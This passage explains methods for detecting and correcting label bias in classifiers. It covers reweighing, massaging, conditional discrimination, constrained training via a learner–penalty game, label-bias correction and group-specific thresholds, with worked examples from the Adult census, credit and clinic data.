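A high value means that the classifier has more trouble separating Group 2's positives from its negatives, as one would expect if many of the group's labels were wrong. The measure rose in nearly every data set as the researchers flipped more labels, though it hardly changed on COMPAS.

But the separation difference can also be high when every label is correct. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of people with one set of features are positives and 30% of people with another set are. If half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2 have the first set, the separation difference is about 0.17. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ, which was also the problem with the clinic's files.

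Another approach looks for individual labels that cause mistakes. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, estimated how the error on a test case k would change if a training case j counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L_k · H⁻¹ · ∇L_j

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient ∇L_j is how the loss on case j changes with the model's parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves. A positive influence means that giving case j more weight would increase the loss on case k, so case j may be mislabelled.

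The method worked well on handwritten digits. After the researchers relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, a cutoff on the influence score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. It worked much less well on CheXpert, where they had changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Of the ten training images with the most harmful influence on one misclassified X-ray, only three had flipped labels.

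In both tests, the researchers flipped labels by class, without regard to sex or race, and calculated influence on test cases that the model got wrong. Finding those cases requires test labels accurate enough to reveal the mistakes. If doctors miss the same illness in the same group throughout the records, a classifier that also misses it will appear correct, and the calculation will leave those cases out.

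Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) estimate label bias without clean test labels in a related task, outlining objects in images (*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*). They compare each human outline with the confident predictions of a model trained on other images, then check whether disagreements are more common in one group. They call the results proxy estimates because a disagreement may also be the model's mistake. Their method for correcting the outlines needs a reference group with cleaner labels. To choose that group automatically, they look for low training error, which may simply mean that the group's images are easier.

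Developers therefore still need some independently checked labels. Since these are usually scarce for disadvantaged groups, Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritizing them for testing over training. Even a small checked sample can show that a classifier misses most of a group's positives, while a much larger test set with the original labels might not.

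## Reweighing and relabelling the Adult census data

A developer who suspects that training data are biased can give some people more weight or change some of the labels before training a classifier. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out simple algorithms for both and tried them on Adult, the US census records in which Ceccon and colleagues later flipped women's labels. A positive is a person who earns over $50,000 a year. A positive prediction is good for the person, as it would be if a bank used it to grant loans.

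Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the share of men predicted positive minus the share of women predicted positive. They want to reduce this gap to zero, which is demographic parity, while losing as little accuracy as possible. They also want the classifier to make predictions without using a person's sex, since a company might have to defend that use in court. The overall share of positives should stay about the same, because a bank, for example, can make only a limited number of loans.

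### Why deleting the group column fails

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that records sex. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, which sort people by asking a series of simple questions about their features, with and without the group column in four data sets. These are the gaps in the trees' predictions, in percentage points:

| Data set | With group column | Without group column |
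|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Adult | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |

On Adult, deleting the sex column made the gap slightly larger. The remaining data include proxies for sex, such as marital status and a relationship column with values like "husband" and "wife". Kamiran and Calders also deleted the features most closely related to sex, one after another. This reduced the gap but lowered accuracy, and almost all of their other methods gave a better trade-off between the two.

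### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and gives each person a weight that depends only on group and label:

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. A combination that is rarer than it would be under independence therefore gets a weight above 1.

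In the version of Adult without incomplete records, about 68% of people are men, and 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women are high earners. For every 10,000 people, that gives:

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 364 | 2.19 | 796 |
| Other women | 2,836 | 0.85 | 2,404 |
| High-earning men | 2,125 | 0.80 | 1,692 |
| Other men | 4,675 | 1.09 | 5,108 |

With unrounded weights, high earners now make up a weighted 796 of 3,200 women and 1,692 of 6,800 men. Both shares are 24.9%, the same as in the data as a whole, so group and label are independent. Reweighing always makes them independent, because the weight cancels the actual share of each combination of group and label and leaves P(A = a) × P(Y = y).

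Training then minimises the total weight of the errors instead of their number, and misclassifying a high-earning woman counts 2.75 times as much as misclassifying a high-earning man. If sex is one of the classifier's inputs, this is equivalent to using a different threshold for each group. The weights multiply a woman's odds of being a high earner, p/(1 − p), by 2.19/0.85, or about 2.6, and a man's by about 0.73. With the usual threshold of one half, a woman is therefore classified as a high earner when her probability in the unweighted data is above 0.28, while a man needs 0.58. The court in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' paper would have had to set such thresholds openly, whereas here they are hidden in the training data. If sex is not an input, part of the benefit goes to anyone with features typical of women, including men.

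Making group and label independent in the weighted data does not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions, because a threshold can turn the same average score into different shares of positives. Other methods, such as the one in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), adjust the weights during training until the classifier meets a fairness constraint. Kamiran and Calders' formula needs only four counts, which helps explain why weights appeal to public bodies such as Amsterdam's welfare office.

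### Massaging and resampling

Kamiran and Calders call their relabelling method "massaging", and first proposed it in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), where they tested it on credit approvals. It works as follows:

1. Train a first classifier on the original data and use it to score everyone.
2. List the women with negative labels, starting with the highest score.
3. List the men with positive labels, starting with the lowest score.
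4. Change the labels of the first M people on each list.
5. Train the final classifier on the altered data.

They illustrate relabelling with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were hired, a gap of 40 percentage points. The highest-scoring rejected woman has an estimated 40% chance of being hired, and the lowest-scoring hired man has a 69% chance. Swapping their labels leaves three men and three women labelled as hired.

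To find M in general, note that promoting M women raises the women's base rate by M divided by the number of women, and demoting M men lowers the men's by M divided by the number of men. The gap closes when

M = gap × (number of women × number of men) / (total number of people)

The full Adult data have 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points, so M is 2,106. Massaging raises the women's base rate of high earners by 13 points, from about 10.9% to about 24%, and lowers the men's by 6.5 points to the same level. More than half of the women labelled as high earners after massaging therefore have a changed label.

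Relabelling changes the labels of borderline people on the assumption that prejudice is most likely to have decided their cases. A prejudiced employer would probably still hire an outstanding woman and reject a hopeless one. Changing borderline labels should also reduce accuracy the least. The first classifier learns from the biased labels, but it only has to rank women against women and men against men, so a penalty that lowers every woman's score by the same amount doesn't change the rankings.

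Some learning algorithms can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, duplicating people in the combinations of sex and label with weights above 1 and dropping people from the others. In one of their examples, 8 women and 12 men have positive labels, and 12 women and 8 men have negative ones. Resampling brings each of these four groups to 10 people. Uniform sampling picks the people to duplicate or drop at random, and preferential sampling picks borderline cases, using a ranking like the one in massaging.

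### The cost in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders tried their methods with several kinds of classifier, which they tested on unaltered records. On Adult, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. For a classifier that compares each person with the seven most similar people in the training data, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and gap, while reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse. In the Dutch census and in Communities and Crimes, the methods also considerably reduced gaps of around 40 points, with little loss of accuracy.

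Repaired data affected some classifiers more than others. With massaging, classifiers that compared each person with only a few neighbours had smaller gaps and lower accuracy than those that used many, because a single changed label matters less when it is averaged with eighteen others.

Some loss is inevitable, because the test labels contain the gap that the methods are meant to remove. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a classifier starts out always right and the number of positives stays fixed, closing the gap by one point costs at least this much accuracy, in points:

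2 × (share of women) × (share of men)

For Adult, that is 0.44 points of accuracy per point of gap, so closing the whole 19.45-point gap would lower accuracy by 8.6 points. This equals the 4,212 changed labels as a share of 48,842 people. Real classifiers can lose less accuracy, since the changes can be made to their least confident predictions, some of which were wrong anyway. The decision tree's accuracy fell by 1.75 points as its gap narrowed by 13.2. By another of their theorems, changing predictions at random within each group to get the same reduction would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points.

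"Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded labels, so a classifier that corrected a biased label would be scored as wrong. Kamiran and Calders concede that this measure is debatable, but argue that any other would require an assumption about whose labels are wrong and would then favour methods built on the same assumption.

### What each repair assumes

The methods themselves also make assumptions about what went wrong. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work these out by imagining a fair population and asking how different biases would distort the records. In their model of label bias, some labels flip, with a probability that depends only on a person's group and true outcome. If a share u of a group's positives become negative and a share v of its negatives become positive, then for people with features x:

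recorded probability = (1 − u) × true probability + v × (1 − true probability)

With v = 0, this is Elkan and Noto's formula for missed cases. In the model of selection bias, the labels are correct but some people are missing, again with a probability that depends only on group and outcome. Then:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of positives kept / share of negatives kept)

Reweighing multiplies each group's odds by a constant, so it can reverse selection bias. Label bias changes the probabilities linearly, and multiplying the odds does not undo that.

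For example, take two groups of 1,000 people. Half of each group have strong school records and an 80% chance of being positives, and half have weak records and a 20% chance. Now let half of Group 2's positives either go missing or get a negative label. A perfectly trained classifier that can see the group would give these scores:

| | True probability | Positives missing | Same, reweighed | Positives mislabelled | Same, reweighed |
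|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong record | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Group 2, strong record | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Group 1, weak record | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Group 2, weak record | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

When people are missing from the data, reweighing gives equal scores to people with equal records. All the scores are slightly low because the data contain too few positives overall, and the formula does not correct for this. When labels are wrong, reweighing narrows the difference between the groups but does not remove it. Everyone in this example still falls on the correct side of 0.5, but a person with a true probability of 0.65 would score 0.53 in Group 1 and 0.46 in Group 2.

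Massaging the mislabelled data would promote 125 people in Group 2 and demote 125 in Group 1. About 83 of the promotions would restore a correct label. The other 42 would be mistakes, as would all 125 demotions, because Group 1's labels were already correct. The number of wrong labels would rise from 250 to about 333. Yet a classifier trained on the massaged labels would flag everyone with a strong record and nobody with a weak one, which is the best rule for both groups. If the positives were missing from the data rather than mislabelled, every change would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

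Favier and colleagues also prove that selection bias can make demographic parity the wrong target, even if the groups are truly alike. In the example with missing positives, only 300 of the 750 people left in Group 2 have strong records, so the best rule flags 40% of them and 50% of Group 1. Equalising the shares in these data would mean flagging people in Group 2 with weak records or passing over people in Group 1 with strong ones. The theorem holds whenever selection favours negatives over positives in one group but not in the other, as long as the features carry some information about the outcome. Such bias is a particular problem for methods that equalise a classifier's predictions. Reweighing equalises the training labels instead, so the predictions can still differ.

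Data can sometimes rule out label bias. Favier and colleagues give an example in which no man with only a bachelor's degree is a positive and every man with a doctorate is. Neither could happen if labels flipped at random within a group, so the men's recorded base rate of 71% must be the true one. Only two-thirds of women with doctorates are positives, so some women's labels may have been flipped, but their true base rate could still be no higher than 41%. Label bias therefore can't reconcile these data with equal true base rates. Selection bias can explain any gap, so no data set can rule it out. The test for label bias also assumes that labels flip at random within a group, which can be false. In the diagnoses that Jeong and colleagues studied, doctors missed some kinds of patients far more often than others.

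The experiment in *How to be fair?* supports only half of the theory. Favier and colleagues generated artificial data with equal base rates, added increasing amounts of each bias and tested random forests (many decision trees that vote) on the fair data. Reweighing did badly on label bias, as expected, but also fell short on selection bias. They had no theoretical explanation for the selection bias result, but suggested that random forests may respond less to weights than other classifiers do.

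### Later tests with known bias

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, ran a larger comparison on real data. They looked for records with almost no gap and chose the results of Portuguese school pupils and of about 14,700 students on two Open University courses. They treated these results as fair, added bias against boys or men to the training data, and tested the classifiers on the original results.

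For label bias, they lowered men's scores before applying the pass mark. They also removed people in several ways. In "self-selection", men with low scores were the most likely to disappear, as if weaker candidates from one group had never applied. In "malicious selection", men who passed and women who failed disappeared. The table summarises what happened at all but the most extreme levels of bias:

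| Method | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped | Came close to the fair result | Came close to the fair result |
| Massaging | Mostly helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Deleting the group column | Mostly helped | Came close to the fair result | Came close to the fair result |

Legast and colleagues also used random forests and found that reweighing worked well on selection bias, which counts against Favier and colleagues' explanation for their own result. But selection bias often did little harm, because with plenty of data and informative features, even the untreated classifiers mostly learned the right patterns.

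Massaging failed worst under self-selection because it changed labels in the wrong direction. Once the weaker men have gone, the remaining men pass more often than the women. Legast and colleagues' version of massaging still promoted men and demoted women, because the analyst decides in advance which group is disadvantaged. Reweighing adapts because its formula gives a larger weight to whichever combination of group and label is too rare.

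Deleting the group column worked better on the student records than Kamiran and Calders' results on Adult would suggest, because sex was almost unrelated to students' results in the original records. Legast and colleagues would expect it to perform worse if other features had revealed sex more clearly. Deleting the column still lowered accuracy when label bias affected most of the data, as it did on a course where 82% of the students were men. On that course, massaging and column deletion looked good when tested against the biased labels, but both had lost a lot of accuracy when tested against the original labels.

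All these tests assume that the groups are alike. In a hiring experiment, researchers can ensure this by design. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from a study in which about 40,000 fictitious résumés were sent to more than 13,000 US job openings, with applicants of comparable skill and different ages. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the older ones, and the difference can be attributed to age. Classifiers trained on data with equalised callback rates appeared fair by the usual measures, but showed a disparity of about 10% when Sariola and colleagues also corrected the test labels.

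Their alternative is a more selective kind of relabelling. They estimate how much age affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then change the labels of the young applicants who seem to have gained most and the older ones who seem to have lost most. This reduced disparities by up to 60% compared with equalising callback rates. However, they used the same kind of estimate to choose which test labels to change, so the test probably favours the new method.

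### Gaps that are real or have an explanation

In most data, the groups may really differ, and the main objection to reweighing and massaging is that they remove the gap in recorded rates whether or not it is real. Suppose that doctors at the clinic detect 60% of illness in both groups, so the recorded rates of 12% and 6% reflect a true twofold difference. With groups of equal size, reweighing would lower the threshold for Group 2 to a 0.39 probability of recorded illness and raise it for Group 1 to 0.58. The clinic would then test a Group 2 patient whose probability is 0.40 and turn away a Group 1 patient whose probability is 0.55, even though the Group 1 patient is more likely to be ill.

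The 2,106 women in Adult whom massaging relabels as earning over $50,000 did not earn that much, so their original labels were correct. Changing them makes sense only if the aim is to predict something other than income, such as what the women would have earned with equal treatment, or if the user wants equal results for another reason. Kamiran and Calders consider both kinds of case. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau's records favour white men for top jobs, so the labels are a poor guide to merit. In another, a bank finds that ethnicity predicts default because it correlates with whether a borrower's family can help with repayments. The bank's labels may be accurate, but it is not allowed to use ethnicity in this way. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

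A gap can also be partly legitimate. Men in Adult work 42 hours a week on average and women 36, which accounts for some of the difference in income. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, propose removing only the part of a gap that such factors do not explain. Their example is an imaginary university with two programmes:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to medicine | 800 | 200 |
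| Accepted in medicine | 15% | 25% |
| Applied to computer science | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted in computer science | 35% | 45% |
| Accepted overall | 19% | 41% |

The overall gap is 22 points, but men have an advantage of only 10 points within each programme. The rest arises because most women apply to medicine, where competition is stiffer. To separate the two parts, Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that without discrimination each programme would have accepted everyone at the average of its rates for men and women, which is 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science. At those rates, 36% of men and 24% of women would get in. In general, with e standing for the programme:

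explained gap = Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × average acceptance rate in e

This comes to 12 points, leaving 10 unexplained. They average the two rates instead of using each programme's overall rate. Medicine's overall rate is only 17%, partly because it has so many women applicants and the university treats women worse. Using that rate would attribute some of the discrimination to women's choice of programme.

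The "local massaging" method sorts applicants by programme, then swaps labels within each programme until men and women both have the average acceptance rate. That takes 50 changes in each direction. Ordinary massaging would take 110 and would leave women with an advantage, because it would equalise the overall acceptance rates even though more women apply to the harder programme.

Ordinary massaging can even harm the group that is already disadvantaged. If 80% of the men applied to medicine and 80% of the women to computer science, with each programme's acceptance rates unchanged, the university would accept 31% of women and 29% of men. Massaging based only on these totals would take places from women, even though their acceptance rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes.

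Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same problem in Adult. When they counted marital status as a legitimate explanation, ordinary massaging and preferential sampling left men worse off than comparable women. Hours worked and age gave similar but smaller effects. Local versions of both methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero in nearly every case, and accuracy fell by at most 5%. The local versions worked less well on the Dutch census, where few features correlate strongly with sex. Because hardly any two people match on every feature, Žliobaitė and colleagues allowed for several explanations at once by grouping people with similar features and comparing men and women within each group.

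It can't be determined from the data alone which explanations are legitimate. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or to experts in the field, and warn that "husband" and "wife" explain much of the income gap in Adult mainly because they reveal a person's sex. Working hours look like a more legitimate explanation, but the method takes them as given. If some women work fewer hours because employers refuse them full-time jobs, local massaging will treat the resulting loss of income as explained and leave it in the training data.

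## Training under a fairness constraint

Reweighing and massaging equalise the training labels, but the classifier's predictions can still differ between groups. Constrained training looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose predictions meet a fairness criterion. In the loan examples below, a positive is a borrower who repays, and a positive prediction benefits the applicant because the lender approves the loan.

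### A game between a learner and a penalty setter

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set out a general method. For demographic parity, the problem is:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

The user chooses ε, the largest permitted difference between a group's share of positive predictions and the overall share. Standard training programs minimise errors but have no way to obey a side condition like this, so the method puts a price on breaking it. Each group has two constraints, one against too many positive predictions and one against too few. With a penalty λₖ of zero or more for each constraint k, the quantity to minimise becomes:

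L = error rate + Σ λₖ × (difference in constraint k − ε)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two parts of the algorithm. A learner chooses a classifier to make L small, and a penalty setter chooses the penalties, up to a fixed total, to make L large. If the classifier violates a constraint, raising that constraint's penalty increases L, and the learner then chooses a classifier that violates it less. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, the learner has the most accurate solution that meets the constraints, up to a small error that depends on the limit on the penalties.

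The learner's move is ordinary training in which some mistakes cost more than others. Let pₐ be group a's share of the data, and let λₐ be the penalty for giving the group too many positive predictions minus the penalty for giving it too few. Then:

cost of predicting 0 = 1 if Y = 1, otherwise 0

cost of predicting 1 = (1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0) + λₐ/pₐ − Σλ

The last sum runs over all groups. With two groups of equal size, the extra cost of a positive prediction is +δ in one group and −δ in the other, where δ is the difference between their λs.

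Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 in each group. In both groups, 80% of those with a strong credit record repaid, compared with 30% of those with a weak one, but strong records are more common in Group 1. The lender wants exact demographic parity.

| | People | Round 1 | Round 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong record | 60 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Group 1, weak record | 40 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
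| Group 2, strong record | 30 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Group 2, weak record | 70 | Reject | Approve | Approve 3 in 7 |
| Share of Group 1 approved | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of Group 2 approved | | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| Errors | | 51 | 79 | 63 |

In round 1, the penalties cancel out and the learner just minimises errors. It approves everyone with a strong record, which leaves a gap of 30 points. The penalty setter responds by raising the loss for approvals in Group 1 and lowering it in Group 2. If δ is now 0.5, approving people in Group 2 with a weak record has an average loss of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Rejecting them has an average loss of 0.3, because 30% of them would have repaid, so the learner approves them all in round 2. In Group 1, approving people with strong records now has an average loss of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, still less than the 0.8 for rejecting them, so decisions in that group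 don't change.

The gap is now 40 points in the other direction, so the penalty setter lowers δ again. As the rounds continue with smaller adjustments, δ settles around 0.4, where the learner's loss is the same whether it approves or rejects Group 2's weak records, and the learner alternates between the two classifiers. The algorithm outputs the average of all the rounds. Here, that means choosing at random for each applicant, using the first classifier with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7, which gives both groups an approval rate of 60%.

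The result is randomised because no fixed rule based on these features can achieve exact parity with as few errors. Group 1's approval rate can only be 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%, and Group 2's can only be 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%. A fixed rule therefore achieves exact parity only by approving everyone, which makes 95 errors, or nobody, which makes 105, while the mixture makes 63. The drawback of the mixture is that two people in Group 2 with the same weak record can get different decisions by chance.

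A lender who finds this unacceptable can use a grid search, which tries many values of the penalties and keeps the single classifier with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the grid search did about as well on new data, but it is practical only when there are few groups. With four groups, the search would have three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

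The same method works for equal opportunity and equalized odds, with separate penalties for people with positive and negative labels. It cannot impose predictive parity, because that criterion applies only to the people the classifier predicts positive, and that set changes with each classifier. The guarantee on new data is weaker for small groups. For most common kinds of classifier, the gap may exceed the permitted limit by twice as much when a group is a quarter of the size.

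Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and the bar exam results of 20,649 US law students, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the learners. It matched or beat the alternatives on nearly all the data sets. Reweighing balanced accuracy and fairness well but often left a substantial gap, and massaging was often worse than another method on both measures. Most methods could remove much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where errors rose the most. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with more than two classes.

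### Working back to the true labels

Agarwal and colleagues' method treats the recorded labels as correct and gives up some accuracy for fairness. Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use similar mathematics to correct for bias in the labels. They assume that the true labels meet the fairness criterion, and that whoever recorded the labels tried to be accurate but was biased by some amount. Under these assumptions, the recorded label function is the closest one to the true one that has that amount of bias.

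They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a person whose true probability of being a positive is t and whose recorded probability is r, it is:

r log(r/t) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − t))

To find the closest r with a given bias, add a penalty term λ × c × r, where c is the effect on the fairness criterion of predicting this person positive. For demographic parity, c is 1/pₐ − 1 for members of group a and −1 for everyone else. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives:

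log(r/(1 − r)) = log(t/(1 − t)) − λc

Rearranging this, with one term for each constraint, recovers the truth from the records:

true odds = recorded odds × exp(Σ λₖcₖ)

Weighting the examples can make this correction without changing any label. If the exponential factor for a person is f, a positive label gets the weight f/(1 + f) and a negative label gets 1/(1 + f). Suppose f is 4 and half of the people with certain features have positive labels. Each positive label gets a weight of 0.8 and each negative label gets 0.2, so positive labels make up 80% of the total weight, which is their true share.

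The λs are unknown, so the algorithm finds them by trial:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Measure how far each group's share of positive predictions is from the overall share.
3. Raise λ for groups whose share is too low and lower it for groups whose share is too high, in proportion to the difference.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain and return to step 2.

Jiang and Nachum ran this for 100 rounds. They think their method has a legal advantage over the game. If δ rose above 1 in the lender's example, the learner would be penalized less for approving a Group 2 borrower who had defaulted than for rejecting that person, so it would in effect be training on a changed label. They note that a court might regard this as using falsified data.

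The correction assumes that bias multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same factor. If the factor is a quarter, a true probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50 in the records, but 0.98 only falls to 0.92. A biased manager who still recognises outstanding candidates could produce this pattern. If doctors missed half of a group's illness at random, however, 0.98 would become 0.49, and Favier and colleagues' analysis of reweighing showed that multiplying the odds cannot undo that kind of error. The version for demographic parity also assumes that the true base rates are equal.

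Jiang and Nachum compared their method with separate thresholds for each group and with a Lagrangian method that replaces the constraints with smoother approximations. The Lagrangian method is not Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, so the comparison provides little evidence about the game. Each cell gives the test error rate, then the violation of demographic parity, which measures how far groups' shares of positive predictions are from the overall share.

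| Data set | No constraint | Group thresholds | Lagrangian | Jiang and Nachum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.2%, 0.117 | 16.6%, 0.013 | 20.5%, 0.020 | 16.5%, 0.004 |
| Bank marketing | 9.4%, 0.035 | 9.7%, 0.007 | 10.5%, 0.013 | 9.6%, 0.006 |
| COMPAS | 31.5%, 0.205 | 32.5%, 0.020 | 40.2%, 0.050 | 35.4%, 0.016 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.6%, 0.421 | 32.1%, 0.065 | 28.5%, 0.052 | 30.1%, 0.011 |
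| German credit | 24.9%, 0.077 | 24.9%, 0.035 | 25.5%, 0.041 | 25.2%, 0.014 |

They also tested equal opportunity, equalized odds and a version of demographic parity in which the classifier could not see the group. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 combinations of data set and criterion. The fairness result means little on Communities and Crime, because their method was wrong about 30% of the time there, and a classifier that never predicted high crime would be too, since roughly that share of the communities count as high-crime.

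As in Kamiran and Calders' tests, some of the extra errors on Adult may be correct predictions that disagree with a biased label. Adult has no true labels to check this against, so Jiang and Nachum ran another test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked 20% of the training images at random, labelled them all as twos and required the classifier to predict "two" 10% of the time, the correct rate. On correctly labelled test images, their method was 96.2% accurate, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, 94.1% for the Lagrangian method and 97.9% for training on the true labels.

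The test was easier than most real cases in two ways. The researchers knew the true rate of twos and gave it to the algorithm, but nobody knows the true rate of drug use or reoffending in a police data set. Most images of every digit also kept their correct label, so a classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would have made few mistakes even without a correction.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

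A simpler approach is to train a classifier without a constraint and then choose a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in the paper that introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. For equal opportunity, one threshold per group is enough, because lowering a group's threshold can raise its true positive rate to match the other group's.

Equalized odds is harder, because a single threshold has to match two rates at once. The solution is to give each group two thresholds, approve everyone above the upper one, reject everyone below the lower one and decide the rest by lottery. A lottery can only make predictions for a group less accurate, so every group ends up with the error rates of the group that the score predicts worst.

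Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. As a share of the highest possible profit, the lender would keep:

| Rule | Profit kept |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
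| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The scores were most accurate for white borrowers. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, but equalized odds does not, which explains much of the difference in cost. Hardt and colleagues regard the cost as a useful incentive, because the lender can reduce it by finding better ways to predict repayment in the other groups.

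They also proved that adjusting thresholds gives close to the lowest error of any classifier that meets the criterion, provided the original score is close to the true probability of a positive label given the features and group. In the lender's example, adjusting thresholds leads to the same rule as the game, with a lottery for Group 2's weak records. A firm can also add thresholds to a classifier it already uses, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used this method in its eight cross-domain evaluations for that reason. But the firm must know each applicant's group and treat applicants differently because of it. Constrained training needs the group only during training, which matters where the law forbids using it in decisions.

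### Comparing the approaches

Agarwal and colleagues found that group thresholds removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than their own method. Many later papers also reported improvements over thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that such comparisons had two common flaws. Researchers usually set thresholds to remove the whole gap, while the competing methods left some of it and so stayed more accurate. The methods also started from different models, so a better result could come from the underlying model rather than the fairness method.

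Cruz and Hardt compare the methods on equal terms by reversing the constraint, a step they call "unprocessing". They take a classifier trained to be fair and choose the threshold for each group that minimises errors, which shows how accurate the classifier's scores are without the constraint. They then pick the model with the most accurate scores, whatever method produced it, and adjust its thresholds to meet increasingly strict versions of equalized odds.

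Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models using 20 methods and combinations of methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' game and grid search. Five prediction tasks used US census survey data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and covered income, employment, health insurance coverage, commuting time and whether people had moved house. They ran each task once with four racial groups and once with two. A sixth data set covered 49,075 people's use of medical care. In all 11 comparisons, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The game and the grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model.

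On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that longer training may partly explain this, and they cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data. But once a developer had those scores, they could get any desired balance between accuracy and fairness by setting thresholds.

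The result may not extend to images or text, which the study left out, or to small data sets, where scores are less accurate. Results on the medical data varied the most. Theorists have constructed cases in which adjusting thresholds is clearly worse than training with the constraint, although the study found no such case among its 11,000 models.

A newer benchmark also favours thresholds, though under unusual conditions. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records, generated with random noise that protects privacy by limiting each individual's influence on the data. They used versions of Adult, COMPAS and a census income data set, and artificial data with known bias, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Reweighing and two methods that adjust predictions after training, one of them for equalized odds, reduced gaps most reliably. Agarwal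 and colleagues' game preserved accuracy but reduced the gaps less. In the main experiments, however, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjustments on real records, while the game learned only from synthetic ones.

### Recorded labels as the test of fairness

All these methods count errors against the recorded labels. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, they also use those labels to test whether the classifier is fair. Even Jiang and Nachum's method does this, although it is meant to fit the true labels. Imposing either criterion would require knowing whose true label is positive, so the method uses the recorded positives instead.

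Suppose that 100 people in each group at the clinic are ill, half with obvious symptoms and half with subtle ones. Doctors diagnose everyone who is ill in Group 1 but only the obvious cases in Group 2. A classifier that learns a separate rule for each group can reproduce these records perfectly, which means it misses half of the ill people in Group 2. Measured against those records, however, its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. The game would add no penalties, Jiang and Nachum's loop would leave the weights equal, and nobody would see a reason to adjust the thresholds.

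Demographic parity does not depend on labels, so it would reveal a gap if the groups were the same size. But closing the gap means testing 50 more people in Group 2, and the records cannot show which 50, because people with subtle symptoms are labeled negative, as healthy people are. A rule shared by both groups could do better, since Group 1's records show that subtle symptoms indicate illness. Whether a constraint helps therefore depends on which labels are wrong and what the classifier can learn from the rest. Blum and Stangl worked out conditions under which a constraint leads to the best classifier for the true outcome.

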